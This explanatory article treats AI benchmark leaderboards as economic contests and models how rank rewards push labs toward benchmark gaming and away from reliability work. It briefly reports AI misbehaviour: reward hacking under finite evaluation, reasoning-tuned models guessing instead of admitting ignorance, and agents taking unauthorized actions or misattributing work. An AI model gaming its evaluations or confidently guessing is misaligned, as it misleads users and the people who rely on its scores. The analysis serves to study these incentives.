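# How benchmark leaderboards work as contests and steer what AI labs optimize

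## What makes a benchmark leaderboard a contest?

A benchmark leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a common test. Labs, the companies and research groups that build the models, want a high rank because it brings attention, users and money. Economists and computer scientists have therefore begun to study leaderboards as contests, in which each competitor decides how hard to work and what to work on.

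A leaderboard is based on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks (the test set) and a rule for scoring the answers. Older machine-learning benchmarks also came with a fixed training set, so every competitor's system learned from the same data. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically supply only the test set, as Chen, Zhang and Hardt note in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). Each lab chooses its own training data and can choose data that resembles the test.

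A score is usually a plain average. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software-engineering tasks, so a model that passes 396 scores 79.2%. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) that such an average treats every task as equally valuable. A lab that wants a higher average has reason to start with the tasks on which its model is easiest to improve, whether or not anyone needs those tasks done.

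The leaderboard operator is the body that chooses the test and the scoring rule and publishes the ranking. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found 1,045 separate leaderboards for large general-purpose models.

### Known answers and head-to-head votes

SWE-bench Verified is one of the leaderboards that give every model the same questions and check the results against a fixed standard. The other large group of leaderboards has no answer key. The best known of these is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where a visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie. Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking on November 22, based on 9,241,799 votes.

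Arena turns votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a rating so that the differences between ratings match the pattern of wins as closely as possible. Ranking by share of wins would favor AI models that had faced weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the Bradley–Terry method places A above C even if the two have never met. The site originally used Elo ratings, as in chess, which give recent games more weight because a player's strength changes over time. Bradley–Terry suits finished AI models, which do not improve with practice. The site's founders announced the switch in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

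Both systems convert a rating gap into a chance of winning by the same curve. On the usual scale, which *Foundation Model Engineering* sets out, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means that A should win about 91% of the time. At the top of the November ranking stood two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Put the 7-point gap into the formula and Carbon's chance of beating Argon comes out at 51%, barely better than a coin toss. For a gap that a user would notice one has to look much further down. On another list, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,506 and a small Mistral model 1,274, which works out to a 79% chance for the stronger of the two.

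### Payment by place

In a rank-order contest, reward depends on place, not on absolute score. Arena's text ranking illustrates this because Arena computes it both with and without tied votes. Here are the results in both versions for the best-placed models from three labs.

| Lab | Rating with ties | Rating without ties | Place among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,526 | 1,550 | 1 |
| Meta | 1,511 | 1,533 | 2 |
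| Anthropic | 1,507 | 1,526 | 3 |

If a sponsor paid each lab $1 million for every point above 1,500, leaving out the ties would raise Google's payment from $26 million to $50 million, Meta's from $11 million to $33 million and Anthropic's from $7 million to $26 million. If the sponsor instead paid fixed prizes for first, second and third place, leaving out the ties would not change any lab's payment.

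When payment depends on rank, a lab can improve its model, post its best score ever and still lose money because two rivals improved more. Chen and colleagues stress that one model can rise only if another falls. Each lab therefore has to guess what the others will do to work out its own best level of effort. The extreme case is a winner-take-all contest, where only first place earns anything.

The operator has little say over these prizes, which come from the decisions of people who read the rankings.

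### Who takes part

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, distinguish the participants by the information each has. A lab has internal tests and user data, so it knows its model better than outsiders do. A buyer wants a model that works for a particular job but often cannot judge this directly, even after some use, and relies on the published score instead. Investors look at scores, market share and press coverage, and they put more money into labs with high scores, which can then spend more on raising them. Regulators and journalists also read the leaderboards.

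Some of this audience sees little more than the ranking. A 2026 newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models*, reprinted Arena's top 40 as a list of ranks and model names. The effect of rank on sales is harder to determine. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence of a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but good models would both rank high and sell well even if no customer looked at a leaderboard.

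The operator wants people to trust its ranking and keep consulting it, so it has a reason to put the best models on top. Dave and colleagues note that it may also have a conflict of interest if it takes money from the labs whose models it ranks. Its main power is setting the scoring rule. Until October 2026, Arena's ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, included a measure of how quickly a model recovered after a command-line error. A model that made no errors earned no credit on this measure. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operator then switched to counting failures per command, and many models changed rank.

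### Effort, luck and equilibrium

In contest theory, effort is whatever a competitor spends to do better. For a lab, this is mostly researchers' time, data and computing power. Formal models of leaderboards assume that a lab maximizes the reward for the place it reaches minus the cost of its effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two such labs are equally good and compete for a first place worth $10 million and a second place worth $4 million. Each can spend $2 million on preparing its model for the test. If neither does, chance decides the order and each expects $7 million. If only one prepares, it takes first place for certain and keeps $8 million after the expense, while its rival gets $4 million. If both prepare, each has an even chance at first place and expects $5 million after the expense. Each lab therefore does better by preparing, whatever the other does.

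That resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. Here, both labs end up $2 million poorer than if neither had prepared, and their order is still a matter of chance. Some contests have no such equilibrium when each lab must choose one definite level of effort.

Chance also affects real rankings. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, and a different sample would give different scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing random tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and re-ranking 173 models each time. The two models tied for the lead at 79.2% came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn rankings, while the model listed third came first in 26.4%. By this method, 13 models belong in a top tier whose order the benchmark cannot determine.

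Sorting by score also favors lucky models, so among models of similar ability, the leader's score probably overstates what it can do. Xu and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench leaders' scores are overstated by 0.9 percentage points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

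Votes are noisy too. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the lab Cohere, entered two identical copies of one Cohere model on Arena without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The error margins overlapped, so the gap could be due to chance, but a reader of the ranking would have thought one model was better than the other.

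### Better models and better scores

A lab can climb a leaderboard by improving its model or by gaming the benchmark, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in use. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses a broader definition that includes any strategic action to improve a model's position. That seems too broad, because a lab that sets out to climb may well build a better model in the process.

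The clearest case is training on the test set. A lab that trained its model on the 500 SWE-bench tasks and their solutions would get a high score because the model had memorized the 500 repairs. Training on the test task, by contrast, means training on similar questions that aren't in the test, such as thousands of bug reports from other software projects. This raises the score and quite possibly also the model's skill at fixing bugs, which is what customers wanted.

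Much ordinary practice falls between these. A lab may write training examples in a benchmark's exact format, or tune its model with feedback that imitates the benchmark's scoring. Chen and colleagues observe that outsiders can hardly detect such work, that benchmark rules often do not forbid it, and that it does not necessarily involve wrongdoing. Whether it is gaming depends on how much of the gain carries over to real use, which a leaderboard score does not show.

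A gap between benchmark scores and customers' satisfaction can also open without bad intentions. In the simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built, this happens when the benchmarks weight skills differently from the customers and labs learn from their results that investing with the benchmark in mind raises scores faster. The simulated labs have no separate option to cheat and simply respond to their scores.

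### Reliability and abstention

A language model might be asked, "In what year did the first bakery open in Builth Wells?" Builth Wells is a small town in Wales, and the model's training data may well contain nothing on the subject. The model can still guess a year, such as 1841, with a slim chance of being right, or it can answer "I don't know," which is an abstention.

Someone writing a town's history would much rather a model say "I don't know" than give a wrong year, because a wrong year looks just like a right one and ends up in the book. A model's reliability is how far its answers can be trusted, which includes holding back when it is likely to be wrong. Under the common accuracy score, the share of all questions answered correctly, a wrong year and "I don't know" both earn zero, but a guess has a chance of earning a point. Other scoring rules subtract points for wrong answers.

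Head-to-head voting does not obviously discourage confident guessing. LMArena described its ranking as showing which models "people genuinely prefer", and a voter who doesn't know when a bakery opened can't penalize a model for confidently giving the wrong year. Operators can rank some aspects of reliability directly, though. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as unauthorized actions and false attribution.

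### Where the contest picture simplifies

The contest described so far has one table, one round, and labs that depend on their place in it. Real labs enter many tables. Arena alone offers 20 rankings, covering agents, chat, code, images and video, and it divides the text ranking further by field of work. Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text list by 7 points but the list for software and IT services by only 1 point. A lab may also care about being first among a subset, such as models whose weights anyone can download. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that this can make it worthwhile to enter a weak model that has no chance of leading the main table.

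Labs also enter the same leaderboard repeatedly. Between July 13 and October 20, 2026, Arena added five versions of Meta's Muse models to its agent ranking. A Nash equilibrium of a single round cannot describe such a sequence in detail, but Chen and colleagues defend it as a baseline for judging whether the incentives allow a stable outcome or sustain an arms race.

The largest simplification concerns money, because many users never look at a ranking. They use the model that comes with a product they already have, or keep their current one because switching is a nuisance. Others look at the ranking but choose on price. Arena itself recommends on its front page, as a "Daily Driver", a model that costs a tenth as much as the leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives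 software developers access to many models. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. That is a wide band, since the leader would beat a model at its lower edge about seven times in ten.

OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its figures can't show how much of a model's use comes from its rating and how much from its quality. Still, the figures don't look much like a winner-take-all market. Raman and colleagues assume that labs pursue a high rate of wins against their rivals, so a narrow defeat does a lab little harm. A lab with many settled customers may lose almost nothing by slipping from first place to third, and a contest model that bases rewards on rank alone will exaggerate how hard that lab fights to regain first place.

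## How does a reward for rank change what a lab works on?

A lab that depends on its place in a ranking has to decide how much effort a higher place is worth. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) studies the same decision for employees competing for promotion. It seeks to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills do not. It argues that the president's salary is a prize, and that the hope of winning it keeps people in more junior jobs working hard. The same simple algebra applies to two labs competing for first place.

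### What one more point is worth

Take two equally good labs that enter one benchmark. Each lab's score is its effort plus noise:

score = e + ε,

where e is effort, measured by the points it adds on average, and ε is luck, such as drawing tasks that happen to suit the model. Effort costs C(e), and each further point costs more than the last. First place pays R₁ and second place pays R₂. The difference, R₁ − R₂, is the reward gap.

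Lab 1 wins when e₁ + ε₁ is larger than e₂ + ε₂. Rearranged, it wins when the difference in luck, ε₂ − ε₁, is smaller than its lead in effort, e₁ − e₂. Write G(x) for the probability that the difference in luck is below x. Lab 1's expected profit is then

R₂ + (R₁ − R₂) · G(e₁ − e₂) − C(e₁).

In words, the lab collects the second prize whatever happens, adds the reward gap if it wins, and pays for its effort. It should keep adding effort until the next point costs as much as it brings in, which is where

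C′(e₁) = (R₁ − R₂) · g(e₁ − e₂).

C′ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more point. The density g is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with each extra point. Lab 2 faces the mirror image of this equation. Because the labs are alike, both choose the same effort in equilibrium, so the lead is zero and

C′(e) = (R₁ − R₂) · g(0) = M.

M is the value to a lab of one more point on the benchmark. It grows with the reward gap and with g(0), which is large when luck plays a small part and a single point is likely to decide the order. Raising both prizes by $5 million would leave the reward gap, and therefore M, unchanged. It would only make entering the contest more attractive.

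If each lab's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so halving σ doubles M. Suppose the prizes are $10 million and $4 million, and raising a score by e points costs $(e²/4) million.

| Noise σ (points) | M per point | Points each lab adds | Cost to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.85 million | 1.7 | $0.7 million |
| 1 | $1.69 million | 3.4 | $2.9 million |
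| 0.5 | $3.39 million | 6.8 | $11.5 million |

In the first row, g(0) is 0.14, so an extra point raises a lab's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points, and 14% of the $6 million gap is about $0.85 million. In the second row, the labs add twice as many points at four times the cost, but each lab still has an even chance of winning.

The last row is impossible because each lab would be spending $11.5 million to pursue a $10 million prize, when it could spend nothing and collect $4 million for coming second. Lazear and Rosen point out in a footnote that an equilibrium in which each contestant settles on a definite amount of effort exists only if chance matters enough. Chen and colleagues study a leaderboard game with no element of chance and find that in general it has no such equilibrium.

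A σ of 2 is plausible. A model that passes about 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. When two models are tested on the same tasks, they share some of the random error, so the noise in their difference is somewhat smaller than if they were tested on separate sets. Halving the noise would take about 2,000 tasks. This would make the ranking more trustworthy, but it would also double what a lab gains from each point, including points it gets by gaming the test.

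The derivation assumes two equally able labs that choose how much of a single kind of effort to make, but not how much risk to take. In Lazear and Rosen's firm, the employer benefits from all of that effort because it sells what the workers produce. Competition between employers then sets the reward gap so that workers stop adding effort when the extra output would no longer be worth the extra work, which makes paying by rank as efficient as paying by output. None of this carries over to a leaderboard, because buyers and investors create the reward gap without meaning to set anyone's effort, and nobody wants to buy a benchmark point itself.

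### Two kinds of work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test. Both sides can be right, since pay for a measured task makes people work harder and also directs their effort toward that task.

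In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker earns a fixed commission for each unit of measured output. Near the equilibrium, a lab gains M from one more point, however it earns the point, so M can take the place of the commission.

Let a be the lab's reliability work, such as training its model to recognize what it does not know, and let b be gaming. Gaming shows up in the score in full. Of the reliability work, only a fraction β shows up. The lab also earns something from users for reliability, U(a), whatever its rank, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some untested teaching without a bonus. Its profit is

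U(a) + M · (βa + b) − C(a, b).

The numbers in this example are invented and come from neither paper. Suppose β is 0.25, so four units of reliability work raise the score as much as one unit of gaming. Then suppose M rises from 4 to 8, either because first place has become more valuable or because the benchmark has become less noisy.

Suppose first that reliability work costs a²/2 and gaming costs b²/2, with the two costs separate, as if different people did the work with different equipment and neither group could do the other's work. Users pay 4a for reliability. One more unit of reliability work then brings in 4 from users and 0.25M from the ranking, and costs a, so the lab chooses a = 4 + 0.25M. One more unit of gaming brings in M and costs b, so the lab chooses b = M.

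Now suppose that both kinds of work draw on a shared budget of staff and computing power. Their total cost is (a + b)²/2, so each unit of either kind makes the next unit of both more expensive. Users pay 6 ln a, so the first improvements in reliability matter most to them. The lab expands its total work until the cost of another unit, a + b, equals M, the return on gaming. It does reliability work only until the return on another unit of it, 6/a + 0.25M, falls to M, which gives a = 8/M.

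| Costs | M | Reliability work a | Gaming b | Gaming's share of all work | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4 | 5 | 4 | 44% | 5.25 |
| Separate | 8 | 6 | 8 | 57% | 9.5 |
| Shared | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Shared | 8 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 7.25 |

With separate costs, the stronger reward for rank makes the model more reliable. Reliability counts a little toward the ranking, so a lab has reason to work on it slightly more when M is higher. A reader of the leaderboard would still overestimate the progress, because 4 of the 4.25 additional points come from gaming.

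With the shared budget, the lab doubles its total work but halves its work on reliability. Each hour spent on reliability could now have earned 8 through gaming instead of 4. The score nearly triples, so the leaderboard shows its largest relative gain in the case where the model has become less trustworthy.

### How much the two must compete

The two cases differ in what users pay as well as in costs, so they do not isolate the effect of sharing. To do that, keep the user value at 4a and let the cost be a²/2 + b²/2 + c·ab. The number c measures how far gaming makes reliability work more expensive. It is 0 when the costs are separate and 1 when the budget is fully shared. As long as the lab does some of both, it chooses

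a = (4 + (β − c) · M) / (1 − c²).

Everything depends on the sign of β − c. With β at 0.25 and c at 0.1, raising M from 4 to 8 raises reliability work from 4.6 to 5.3. With c at 0.5, the same change cuts it from 4 to 2.7. (At c = 1 the lab jumps from doing nothing but reliability work to doing nothing but gaming, which is why the shared-budget case above used a logarithm.)

In this model, a stronger reward for rank therefore crowds out reliability work only when the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power and too little of the reliability work shows up in the score to offset that competition. The model is more useful than the general complaint that measurement corrupts, because one can look for c and β.

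Holmstrom and Milgrom offer employers two remedies for the neglect of unmeasured work. The first is to pay less for the measured task. They argue that a homeowner who wants careful, courteous work should not offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder would then neglect everything the bonus doesn't cover. No one can apply this remedy directly to a leaderboard, because no one sets the reward for rank. The second remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab can do that by setting up a reliability team with its own staff and chips, but this works only if managers leave the team alone when a rival moves ahead.

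### Do they compete inside labs?

Managers shift resources under pressure from rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red" in late 2025, amid concern that it was falling behind Google. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told Fortune (2025) that a code red signals that the company wants to "marshal resources in one particular area", in this case ChatGPT. The following month, users complained that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes him as saying, "We have limited bandwidth here, and sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect ..."

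That is about as plainly as an executive is likely to describe a shared budget. The example concerns writing rather than reliability, and customers pay for coding, so the favored work was not all about gaming benchmarks. But any user notices clumsy prose on first reading, so work whose neglect takes months to show ought to be even easier to postpone.

Some labs partly separate the tasks. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company trained separately for agentic skills and for alignment, then merged the results into one model. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy. But the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for good results, took four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a chip can't be used for both kinds of training at once.

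Separate teams would not help if training for correct answers itself damaged reliability, and some evidence suggests that it can. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues used 20 datasets to test how well models abstain from answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports their main result: fine-tuning a model to reason made it 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in fields that the training had covered. The average rests on only two pairs of models, but the proposed mechanism is simple: training that rewards only correct final answers favors guessing over admitting failure, as an accuracy score does.

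The damage seems to come from the reward rather than from a limit on what a model can learn. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small, 3-billion-parameter model whose training also rewarded it for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was wrong with them. Its abstentions, explanations and accuracy on answerable questions all improved during training, though it also became modestly more likely to refuse answerable questions.

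For this kind of reliability, c may be fairly small, at least in a model of that size. A lab that wants a model to abstain can change the rewards in training it already does. Other kinds look more expensive. An agent that must give the same result on every run, or cope when a tool fails, needs testing under many conditions, which takes engineers and a lot of computing power.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these broader qualities in 15 models released over 24 months. Their twelve metrics include whether an agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task, whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly and was similar across the major developers. The latest models'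 stated confidence did generally match their success rates better.

This looks more like the case with separate costs, where both kinds of work increase and reliability gets a smaller share. But it doesn't settle the matter, because AI labs' budgets grew enormously in those two years, and a lab with a growing budget can give reliability a shrinking share without cutting it. Reliability may also be harder to improve. To estimate c, one would need to know how many people and chips a lab assigned to each kind of work before and after a rival overtook it.

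### How much reliability reaches the score

An accuracy score gives no credit for abstaining, so β for abstention is zero at best. Agent benchmarks pose a different difficulty because many things can go wrong.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to the training of a single AI model, whose evaluation covers some aspects of quality and misses others. The paper counts at least one aspect for each tool an agent can use, and another for each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects to check, and one with 20 tools has at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects it covers shrinks toward zero.

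The count does not measure importance. A test that covers the five aspects users care about most could have a high β while ignoring the other 205. Wang and Huang also assume a fixed total budget of effort, so their model takes for granted the competition that is in doubt for labs. Their more useful result for leaderboards is that an aspect the evaluation covers will still get too little effort if its weight in the score is below its real value. Adding a few questions about reliability to a long benchmark would leave β low.

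### Benchmark work that carries over

So far b has stood for pure gaming, but much benchmark work, such as training on other projects' bug reports, may also help users. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a single general factor often accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. They also cite studies finding that models' rankings on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, carried over well to other sets of images.

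This reply is strong. In the shared-budget case, users lose 4.2 units of value when reliability work falls from 2 to 1, while benchmark work rises by 5 units. If each of those 5 units were worth 0.9 to users in other ways, they would gain more than they lost, holding the lab's choices fixed. The multitask argument therefore supports the claim that users lose reliability, but not the claim that they are worse off overall. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, since a local historian who needs to hear "I don't know" gets little from a model that repairs more software.

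The ImageNet experience may not repeat itself. Because ImageNet came with a fixed training set, competitors had to find better methods, which tend to work on other images too. Language-model labs have the easier option of choosing training data to suit the test. The general factor offers little reassurance either, because it describes how finished models differ, while a lab deciding what to do next looks for the easiest way to gain another point.

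Haupt and colleagues estimated which kind of training raises a score with the fewest resources, using a family of models with 4 billion parameters and a standard set of multiple-choice tests. Fine-tuning on example answers was the most efficient for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from text in bulk, for only 14%. Results for such small models may not hold for large ones. But pretraining presumably carries over to the widest range of tasks, and a lab trying to raise its score with the fewest resources would seldom choose it.

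A contest can favor the better kind of work even when the budget is shared. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models competitors who divide their effort between creative work, which draws on their expertise, and mechanistic work, such as trying out one setting after another. The burden on each competitor depends only on total effort, as in the shared-budget case above. In this model, steeper prizes lead to more creative work, and fewer competitors do only mechanistic work.

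The evidence comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions with cash prizes. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from contests held between 2010 and 2021. The stronger participants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Counting techniques is a crude way to measure effort, but the result suggests that strong competitors don't just tune their programs when they are rewarded for rank.

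The result differs from the shared-budget case because creative work in this model counts fully toward the score, while each further bit of tuning adds less. Kaggle also decides final places using part of the test data on which participants have had no feedback, so tuning to the visible score helps them less. Good ideas on Kaggle make predictions more accurate, and Kaggle ranks participants by that accuracy. A language model's readiness to say "I don't know" adds nothing to an accuracy score, so a bigger prize for first place gives a lab no similar reason to work on it.

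## What happens as first place becomes more valuable?

The reward gap at the top of a leaderboard depends on what customers, investors and others do differently because a model is first instead of second. This gap is hard to estimate.

### What a high rank is worth

Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events, runs a monthly market on which company will have the top model on Arena's text leaderboard. A contract on the winning company pays in full even if its model leads by a single point, and contracts on the other companies pay nothing. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reports $36.3 million in trading for December 2025, and its monthly figures add up to about $202 million over the 15 months to October 2026. Monthly volume had dropped to $4.2 million by the end of that period.

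These figures count the same dollar each time a contract changes hands, and none of the money goes to the labs. The totals are also small for Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, which handle billions of dollars a month according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). The bets show that people care who is first, but someone can bet on a model without using it. Not all bettors read the rankings closely, either. Raab (2025) reported on a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5 after noticing that other people were misreading a ranking site.

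Labs spend money on evaluation. Arena sells evaluation services to labs and other companies, and Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to refine their models. Arena's annualized revenue was $30 million when it announced a funding round in January 2026 and had passed $100 million by October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A smaller competitor, Design Arena, sells labs private evaluations and what Sacra's *Design Arena* calls "launch-day benchmarking", presumably so they have a result to put in the launch announcement. But labs also learn from private evaluations what users dislike about their models, which would be worth paying for even without a public ranking.

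Stock prices react to new models, but the studies measure reactions to releases rather than to leaderboard ranks. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares tend to move with AI news to companies whose shares don't. Over the three trading days surrounding each of 29 releases by leading labs, the first group did about 1.1% better on average. For 36 releases by other labs, the difference was about 0.3%. First-place and second-place models would both count as releases here, so we can infer little about how differently stock prices react to them.

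*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) looks at two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Kimi's maker, fell 35.1% after K3's release, which is at least consistent with one lab's gain being another's loss. But a lot of other news came out in both periods, and part of the reaction to R1 was to the low training cost DeepSeek reported, which no leaderboard ranks.

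*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reports only a correlation between adoption and rank. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer scientists about how they choose models. All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide, mainly to shorten the list of candidates. Colleagues' advice mattered more to the final choice. Pressure to compare one's work with the top-ranked model was strong in language research and absent in several other fields. Eight researchers can't represent the people who buy AI for companies, but their answers suggest that ranking near the top may matter more than ranking first.

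Causal evidence would require a change in rank without a change in quality. This happened in October 2026, when Arena altered its treatment of command-line errors and many agents moved up or down although the models were the same. If developers then switched to the agents that had risen, rank itself would be the likely reason. Luck provides another test, since two models of equal quality can land several places apart. No one appears to have published an estimate from either test, and *The Trust Paradox* lists studies of how leaderboards affect people's choices as future work. The theories below therefore assume the reward gap exists and describe what labs would do if it grew.

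### A contest between finished models

Chen and colleagues model labs that have already built their models. Each model has a quality θ, which rival labs know but the leaderboard operator does not. Labs can add effort e only by gaming the benchmark, for example by training on examples that resemble the test, which raises the score without improving the model. The score v(θ, e) rises with quality and effort, but each unit of effort adds less than the last, and the score eventually levels off. A lab's profit is the reward for its place minus the cost of its effort, and luck plays no part.

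The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that the better model's advantage in reaching a target score grows as the target rises. Chen and colleagues checked this on the Qwen2.5 family of models, using size as a stand-in for quality. They trained each model on examples from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training than the 7-billion-parameter one to reach 86% accuracy, and the difference was larger at 88%.

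These assumptions imply that if every lab settles on a definite amount of effort and none wants to change it, the models must rank in order of quality. Suppose a weaker model ranked ahead of a stronger one. The weaker model's lab would be putting in effort for the extra points that keep it there, and would consider the higher place worth that effort. The stronger model's lab could gain those points with no more effort, and the higher place is worth at least as much to it. It would therefore want to increase its effort, which contradicts the assumption that no lab wants to change.

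Nor can any lab be gaming in such an equilibrium. The weakest model comes last, so its lab is getting nothing for its effort and does better to stop. The next-weakest model now stays ahead of it without any help, so that lab can stop as well, and the same reasoning runs up the table to first place. (This assumes that ties go to the better model. If a coin toss decided ties, a weaker lab might pay to reach one.)

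The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which no lab games the benchmark, and it holds only if no lab would gain by starting to. A lab's overtaking cost is the least it must spend to pass the model just above its own. The equilibrium exists if, at every place, this cost is at least as large as the reward gap to the place above. If the gap is larger than the cost at even one place, some lab will game, so there is no equilibrium.

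A large gap in reward between ranks leads labs to chase each other, and in a winner-take-all contest the only gap is between first and second place. Flat rewards give labs no reason to overtake each other. An introductory sentence in the paper attributes the problem to "sufficiently flat" rewards, but the theorem and its proof support the opposite conclusion.

### Three labs

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, have models that would score 80, 78 and 75 without gaming, and raising a score by x points costs $(x²/4) million. B can pass A for a little over $1 million, and C can pass B for a little over $2.25 million. C would have to spend more than $6.25 million to move from third place to first.

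Suppose first that the places are worth $5 million, $4.2 million and $3 million. B would gain only $0.8 million by moving up one place and C only $1.2 million, which is less than gaming the benchmark would cost either of them. Nobody games it, and the ranking is correct.

If first place becomes worth $8 million and the other rewards stay the same, B can gain $3.8 million at a cost of about $1 million by gaming its score to just above 80. A can then retake the lead by raising its score slightly, and the two can keep overtaking each other this way. Once A's score passes 81.9, B would have to spend more than the $3.8 million at stake to overtake it, so B does better to go back to 78. But A is then spending $0.9 million to beat a rival that has stopped competing, so it does better to return to 80. B can then profit again by moving just above 80.

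The labs in the model choose at the same time, so this back-and-forth is only a way to check each combination of choices. In every combination, some lab would have done better by choosing differently. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an arms race in which labs keep tuning to gain or defend a small advantage.

That result applies only when each lab makes a definite choice. If the labs can randomize, the example has an equilibrium in which each must be unpredictable, like the kicker and goalkeeper in a soccer penalty kick. B will pay $1 million to get just above 80 only if A is likely enough to have stayed at 80. With $3.8 million at stake, that probability has to be 1/3.8, or 26%, so A games the other 74% of the time. Solving for the remaining choices in the same way gives the following results.

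| Value of first place | Chance that A games | Chance that B games | Chance that B finishes first | Average total spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| $8 million | 74% | 24% | 17% | $0.9 million |
| $16 million | 92% | 50% | 31% | $5.9 million |

C stays out in all three cases. Labs presumably don't choose their training budgets at random, but when a lab keeps its preparation secret, its rivals face the same uncertainty as if it did. Once the labs' choices are no longer definite, better models are no longer guaranteed to rank higher. When first place is worth $16 million, the second-best model tops the table almost a third of the time.

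Passing a rival can also take much less training than in this example. Chen and colleagues estimate that just 18 more training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough to change the order of the Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande. This estimate comes from curves fitted to the models' scores, and it describes the easiest overtaking move in a single family of fairly small models. Still, when overtaking takes so little training, almost any reward for moving up would be too large for the labs to settle. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem wherever scores bunch together, either because a test has become too easy, like the general-knowledge test MMLU, or because it is so new and hard that every model does badly.

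### When contestants can do better work

A bigger prize can increase only gaming in this contest, because the labs have no way to improve their models. *Performance Manipulation* lets contestants improve, and its conclusions are much more favorable to steep prizes. Qiu and colleagues framed the April 2026 version around benchmark hacking. The September revision is about labor markets, in particular employers who can no longer tell how much of a job applicant's take-home test AI did, but it still includes the race between language-model companies as an example.

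Each contestant has an ability θ that rivals don't know, and splits effort between creative work a and mechanistic work b. Average performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b).

More able contestants get more from creative work (ν), while mechanistic work (ξ), such as tuning settings, produces the same for everyone. Both have diminishing returns. Actual performance varies randomly around the average, and prizes depend on rank. Contestants also gain something from performing well, whatever their rank.

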